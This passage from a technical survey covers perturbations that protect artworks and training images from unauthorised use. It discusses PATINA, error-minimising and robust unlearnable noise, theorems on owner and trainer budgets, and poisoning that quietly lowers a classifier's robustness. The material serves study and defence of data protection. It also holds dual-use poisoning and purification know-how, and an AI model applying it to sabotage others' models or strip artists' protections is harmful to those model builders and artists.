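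Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, tested six protection methods, not including Glaze or Mist, at nine strengths on 300 artworks. The same method at the same strength protected some works well and others hardly at all. These differences were larger than those caused by chance in fine-tuning. Works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others.

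Hönig and colleagues had also found that some artists were much more vulnerable than others, and pointed out that the tools gave artists no way to check their own vulnerability. Kang and colleagues' system, PATINA, predicts how much protection each method and strength would give a particular picture, then recommends the weakest setting that should be enough. The prediction takes much less computation than fine-tuning a generator to measure the protection.

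They set two standards with the help of five raters. At the lower standard, about half of the generated images have lost the style or are too distorted to use. At the higher one, about 80% have. The table shows the share of artworks that fell short of each standard, using one of the paper's measures of style similarity and the same average visible change for both approaches:

| Standard and artworks | Same setting for every artwork | Setting chosen by PATINA |
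|---|---|---|
| 50% of images unusable, all artworks | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| 50% of images unusable, hardest quarter | 48.4% | 3.0% |
| 80% of images unusable, all artworks | 34.5% | 22.8% |
| 80% of images unusable, hardest quarter | 74.1% | 33.1% |

Choosing a setting for each picture clearly helps, but neither standard is demanding. If half of a generator's images are unusable and each attempt is independent, a copier who generates five images has a 97% chance of getting at least one usable one, and the chance is still 67% at the higher standard. The perturbations are also fairly visible. Their average LPIPS was 0.15 for the lower standard and 0.20 for the higher one, compared with Glaze's usual limit of 0.05. When the Glaze team showed artists pictures altered with a limit of 0.2, only about a third were willing to post them.

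The results in the table assume that the copier fine-tunes on the protected picture without altering it first. In Kang and colleagues' tests, strong purification before fine-tuning removed most of the protection, and no method or strength brought many artworks up to the standard. In such cases, PATINA can still warn artists, before they post a picture, that none of the available settings is likely to protect it.

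## Adversarial training on data perturbed to be unlearnable

Image owners can also perturb their pictures to hinder anyone who wants to train a classifier on them. Unlearnable examples are training data perturbed so that a model trained on them performs badly on unaltered data. Success is measured simply by the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images, whereas for artwork it depends on what people think of an imitation. The trainer can respond with adversarial training, and there are theorems about how large a perturbation it can overcome.

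The outcome depends on two limits on perturbation size, the owner's budget and the trainer's budget. As with Glaze, the owner has to act first, and may change each image by up to the owner's budget before releasing it. The trainer then searches around each released image for the worst perturbation within the trainer's budget.

### How error-minimising noise works

Huang and colleagues introduced error-minimising noise in 2021. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, describe it with a formula that differs from adversarial training in one respect, which is that the inner maximum becomes a minimum:

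$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_o} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\varepsilon_o$ is the owner's budget. The owner uses PGD to lower a model's loss on each image instead of raising it, and also trains that model on the changed images. This is meant to work because a model should learn little from an example it already gets right. With $\varepsilon_o = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, ordinary training on the protected images gave 13.20% test accuracy, compared with 94.66% for training on unaltered images.

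The noise gives the network a shortcut, and even random noise can do so if every image of a class gets the same pattern. Suppose each class has its own random pattern of 3072 values, each +8/255 or −8/255, and a linear classifier scores an image for each class by multiplying the image by that class's pattern, value by value, and adding up the results. The pattern in the image contributes $3072 \times (8/255)^2 \approx 3.0$ to the score for its own class and typically only about 0.05 to any other. A photograph of medium brightness typically contributes less than 1 itself, because the pluses and minuses mostly cancel.

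In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2024), a linear classifier correctly labeled 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on such images can fit them using the added patterns, so it may learn little about what a cat looks like. Unaltered test images don't contain the patterns, so the network's predictions on them are no better than guesses.

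The trainer may not notice the problem, because any released images they set aside to check the model also contain the shortcut. For one version of error-minimising noise, Zhu and colleagues measured 99.99% accuracy on perturbed validation images and 10.02% on unaltered ones.

### A bound that helps the trainer

In 2021, Tao and colleagues proved that adversarial training can counter any such perturbation if the trainer's budget is at least as large as the owner's. Let $R_{\text{nat}}(f, D)$ be a classifier's average loss on the original data and $R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat{D})$ its average worst-case loss around the perturbed data. Then

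$$R_{\text{nat}}(f, D) \le R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat{D}).$$

The proof is short. If the owner moves a colour value from 100 to 108, a trainer with a budget of 8 considers every value from 100 to 116, which includes the original. The loss on the original image therefore can't exceed the highest loss in that range. This holds for every image, so it also holds for the average loss.

This upper bound helps the trainer because it limits how badly the classifier can do on unaltered data, not how robust it can be. For example, a classifier with 60% robust accuracy on perturbed images must have at least 60% clean accuracy on the originals. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will make the worst-case loss small.

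A separate argument shows that a small worst-case loss is possible on the CIFAR-10 training set. If the owner perturbs each image by at most 8/255, an attack of the same size leaves it within 16/255 of the original. Training images of different classes are at least 54/255 apart, so they can't overlap even after this much change. Some classifier would therefore make no errors on the training set under attack, whatever perturbations the owner chose, but it is difficult to find one that also works on new images.

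Tao and colleagues tested six perturbation methods on CIFAR-10 with both budgets at 8/255. Ordinary training on the perturbed images gave 9% to 61% accuracy on unaltered test images. Adversarial training gave 83% to 87%, about the same as the 85% it gave with unaltered training images. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped.

Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better on perturbed images than on unaltered ones. A simple task from the same paper, adapted from that of Tsipras and colleagues, suggests why. The strong feature has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the class, the 10,000 weak ones have means of 0.01 or −0.01, and all have a variance of 1. With both budgets at 0.02, the best linear classifiers for the released data have these accuracies on unaltered data:

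| What the owner does to the weak features | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 92% | 84% |
| Reverses them | 50% | 84% |
| Triples their means | 90% | 92% |

Reversing the weak features in the training data ruins ordinary training, but a classifier trained adversarially doesn't use those features and relies on the strong one. If the data's owner exaggerates the weak features instead, the trainer's adversarial perturbations cancel the exaggeration, and the classifier gives those features about the right weight. Had the data been unaltered, adversarial training would have produced a classifier that doesn't use them.

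### Noise designed to survive adversarial training

Fu and colleagues found that error-minimising noise fails because the trainer's perturbations raise the loss again. They therefore included the trainer's attack in the calculation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_o} \; \max_{\|\delta'\| \le \varepsilon_t} L(\theta, x+\delta+\delta', y) \Big].$$

The owner looks for a perturbation δ that keeps the loss low even after the worst further perturbation δ′ within $\varepsilon_t$, the trainer's expected budget. This can work only if the owner's budget, $\varepsilon_o$, is larger than $\varepsilon_t$. Otherwise the simulated trainer can undo the noise, so the noise cannot bring the loss below its value on the original image.

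Their main test of large perturbations gave the owner a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The robust noise in this table assumed a trainer's budget of 8/255:

| Trainer's budget | Unaltered images | Error-minimising noise | Robust noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 16.84% | 24.08% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 22.46% | 26.30% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 41.95% | 28.31% |
| 6/255 | 86.90% | 52.13% | 31.50% |
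| 8/255 | 84.79% | 64.71% | 36.37% |

At 8/255, adversarial training recovers most of the accuracy lost to error-minimising noise but little of the accuracy lost to robust noise. This is consistent with the bound, because the trainer's perturbation budget is at most half the owner's.

Robust noise fails when the trainer's budget is large enough. Zhu and colleagues tested it with an owner's budget of 8/255 and without the usual random cropping and flipping of training images. Accuracy was 28.50% when the trainer's budget was 2/255, 46.01% at 4/255 and 76.69% at 6/255. At 6/255, accuracy with ordinary error-minimising noise was 76.53%, so the robust version no longer gave extra protection. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) also reports that robust noise and a later variant of it stop working when the trainer's budget exceeds half the owner's.

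Robust noise also takes much more computation and can be fragile. On one graphics card, Fu and colleagues needed 22.6 hours to train the noise generator for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.4 hours for error-minimising noise. The calculation also had to allow for random cropping and flipping. With the owner's budget at 8/255 and the trainer's at 2/255, the trained model's accuracy was 30.69% with this allowance and 91.76% without it.

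### How much larger the owner's budget must be

Zhu and colleagues proved two theorems about when a shortcut can survive adversarial training. They call a perturbed dataset linearly separable if a linear classifier can label every image correctly, and they ask whether the dataset stays separable under every perturbation the trainer may add.

With two classes, an owner could achieve this by taking a perturbation that already makes the classes linearly separable and moving every colour value further in the direction that favours the correct class, by an amount equal to the trainer's budget. The trainer can at most cancel this extra move, which leaves the original shortcut intact.

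According to one theorem, which holds for any number of classes, a shortcut that survives adversarial training exists if the owner's budget exceeds the trainer's by the amount needed to make the data linearly separable. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is almost enough, since two simple kinds of noise at that budget let a linear classifier fit at least 99.87% of the training images. An owner with a budget of 16/255 should therefore be able to resist a trainer with 8/255.

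The other theorem says that four times the trainer's budget is enough, but it has a condition that realistic budgets don't meet. With $N$ images, $C$ classes, $d$ colour values per image and a trainer's budget of ε, it requires

$$e^{-d\varepsilon^2/8} + e^{-d/50} \le \frac{1}{2NC}.$$

For CIFAR-10, this means a trainer's budget of at least 48/255. Four times that is about 194/255, enough to destroy most pictures. At ordinary budgets, the evidence for the factor of four comes from experiments instead. When the owner's budget was 8/255 and the trainer's was 2/255, accuracy stayed below 30% for all three kinds of noise that Zhu and colleagues tested.

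Neither theorem proves that a network will fail to learn from the images. The network may not rely on a linear shortcut even if one exists, although Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to learn linear patterns early in training. Protection doesn't require linear separability. A linear classifier fitted only 78.49% of the images with robust noise at 8/255, but that noise still protected the data against adversarial training with small perturbation budgets.

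### When only some images are protected

Most people control only a few of the images in a training set. Fu and colleagues tested this by perturbing 80% of CIFAR-10 with robust noise at 8/255 and leaving the rest unaltered. The question for an owner is whether the protected images help the trainer at all:

| Trainer's budget | Trained on the unaltered 20% | Trained on everything | Trained on everything, with no protection |
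|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.37% | 82.98% | 92.37% |
| 4/255 | 79.41% | 88.09% | 89.51% |

The protected images were useless to the trainer at 2/255 but nearly as useful as unaltered ones at 4/255, even though the same noise had held accuracy to 48.16% when it covered the whole dataset. A trainer who has some unaltered images may therefore be able to overcome noise that would otherwise work well.

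### Perturbing data to make the model less robust

A data owner may also want to stop others from building a robust classifier. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) added noise to every image in a class to give it features of the next class in a fixed order. For example, pictures of cats might get features of deer but keep the label "cat". A network that learns to label those features "cat" will then misclassify real deer. They computed the noise on an adversarially trained model to find features that adversarial training would not discard.

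With an owner's budget of 32/255 and a trainer's budget of 8/255, the owner's perturbations reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.71% to 0.57% and clean accuracy from 85.14% to 56.52%. The network had more than 95% robust accuracy on its perturbed training images, so the trainer would have had little reason to suspect a problem. But the owner's budget was four times the trainer's, and the attack was much weaker when the trainer's budget was larger. With a trainer's budget of 16/255, robust accuracy was 44.25%, compared with 52.54% for a network trained on unaltered images.

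A subtler attack works even when the budgets are equal. In the simple task above, tripling the weak features lets adversarial training reach 92% clean accuracy, but the resulting classifier relies on those features, which an attacker can reverse at test time. Its robust accuracy is only about 49%, compared with 84% for the classifier that uses only the strong feature.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, found the same effect on CIFAR-10. With both budgets at 8/255, their perturbations raised clean accuracy from 82.17% to 88.07% but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 35.44%. Someone who checked only clean accuracy would therefore miss the loss of robustness.

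They also proved that doubling the trainer's budget is always enough to restore the guarantee. An attacker at test time can move an original image by up to ε, and the owner has already moved the training version by up to ε, so the attacked and training versions are at most 2ε apart. In practice, training at 14/255 restored robust accuracy to 48.63%, with 80.00% clean accuracy.

### Pretrained models and other countermeasures

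Trainers can also start from a pretrained network, with or without adversarial training. Such a network already has useful features, so it may depend less on a shortcut in new training images. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 protected in eight ways. Without adversarial training, its test accuracy was 30.76% with error-minimising noise, 52.88% with robust noise and 76.56% with perturbations that raise the loss. Fu and colleagues had measured between 13% and 27% for these three kinds of noise when training a smaller network from scratch. The networks and settings differ, so pretraining may not account for the whole increase.

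*When Priors Backfire* (2026) also finds that pretraining weakens unlearnable examples, and proposes noise that ties each image to a chosen wrong label so that a pretrained network will rely on the noise. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) tests protection against trainers who keep some layers of a pretrained network fixed. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) reports that existing protection methods did not work on models that learn several tasks at once.

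Simple image processing is often as effective as adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues found that a method based on image compression gave 83.84% accuracy on data with robust noise, while the best form of adversarial training gave 81.06%. Their own method combines strong random alterations to the images with perturbations computed on a small network. On error-minimising noise, it reached 88.01%, compared with 84.00% for adversarial training. On noise that raises the loss, it reached only 61.19%, compared with 84.75% for adversarial training.

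One kind of noise, EntF, targets adversarial training specifically. Adversarial training on images with this noise gave 73.61% accuracy, while ordinary training gave 83.10%. The trainer can try several methods and keep the best model, but needs some unaltered, correctly labeled images to compare them.

Owners can also use perturbations that the trainer's budget doesn't cover, the training-time version of an attack outside the threat model. The One-Pixel Shortcut changes a single pixel in every image of a class, far beyond the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget. When Hapuarachchi and Xiong used adversarial training at 4/255 on these images, accuracy was only 12.20%, compared with about 85% on unaltered data and 51.09% with robust noise. But such a consistent change is easy to detect. A linear classifier fitted all of the protected images but only 48% of unaltered ones.

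Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, perturb the colours of an image separately from its pixels, which allows stronger noise. They report that models trained on the perturbed data had average accuracies of 14.95% to 50.82% under seven countermeasures, lower than for 12 earlier methods. The countermeasures were existing ones, so these figures do not show how well the protection would hold up against one designed to defeat it.

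### What protection costs the owner and the trainer

The trainer wants an accurate classifier and may not care whether it is robust, so a limit on robust accuracy doesn't directly protect the owner. The owner benefits from a different weakness of adversarial training, which is that clean accuracy falls as the trainer's budget rises. Wang, Wang and Wang's results on CIFAR-10 show how much this can matter when the owner's budget is 32/255:

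| Trainer's budget | Clean accuracy after training on unaltered images | Clean accuracy after training on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.60% | 13.12% |
| 4/255 | 90.17% | 22.16% |
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 56.52% |
| 16/255 | 67.94% | 67.36% |
| 32/255 | 34.50% | 32.53% |

With a budget of 16/255, the trainer overcomes nearly all of the noise, but training with such a large budget itself lowers accuracy, leaving it 27 points below that of ordinary training on unaltered images. No other budget in the table does better. When the owner's budget was 8/255, accuracy dropped by only about 8 to 12 points in Tao and colleagues' 2021 tests.

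Even that smaller loss may not be inherent in adversarial training, since the most robust CIFAR-10 network has 93.6% clean accuracy. But such networks benefit from artificial images, and a trainer who has only protected images can't make the same ones, because a generator trained on protected images might reproduce the noise.

Stronger protection requires more visible damage to the pictures. A budget of 32/255 allows each colour value to change by up to an eighth of its full range. Wang, Wang and Wang say this does not affect what their pictures show, but the evidence cited by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that even smaller changes can fool people. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) finds the same conflict in a newer method, where small perturbations are hard to see but protect less well. An owner who needs the pictures to look unaltered is therefore limited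 to budgets that a trainer can match while losing only a modest amount of accuracy.
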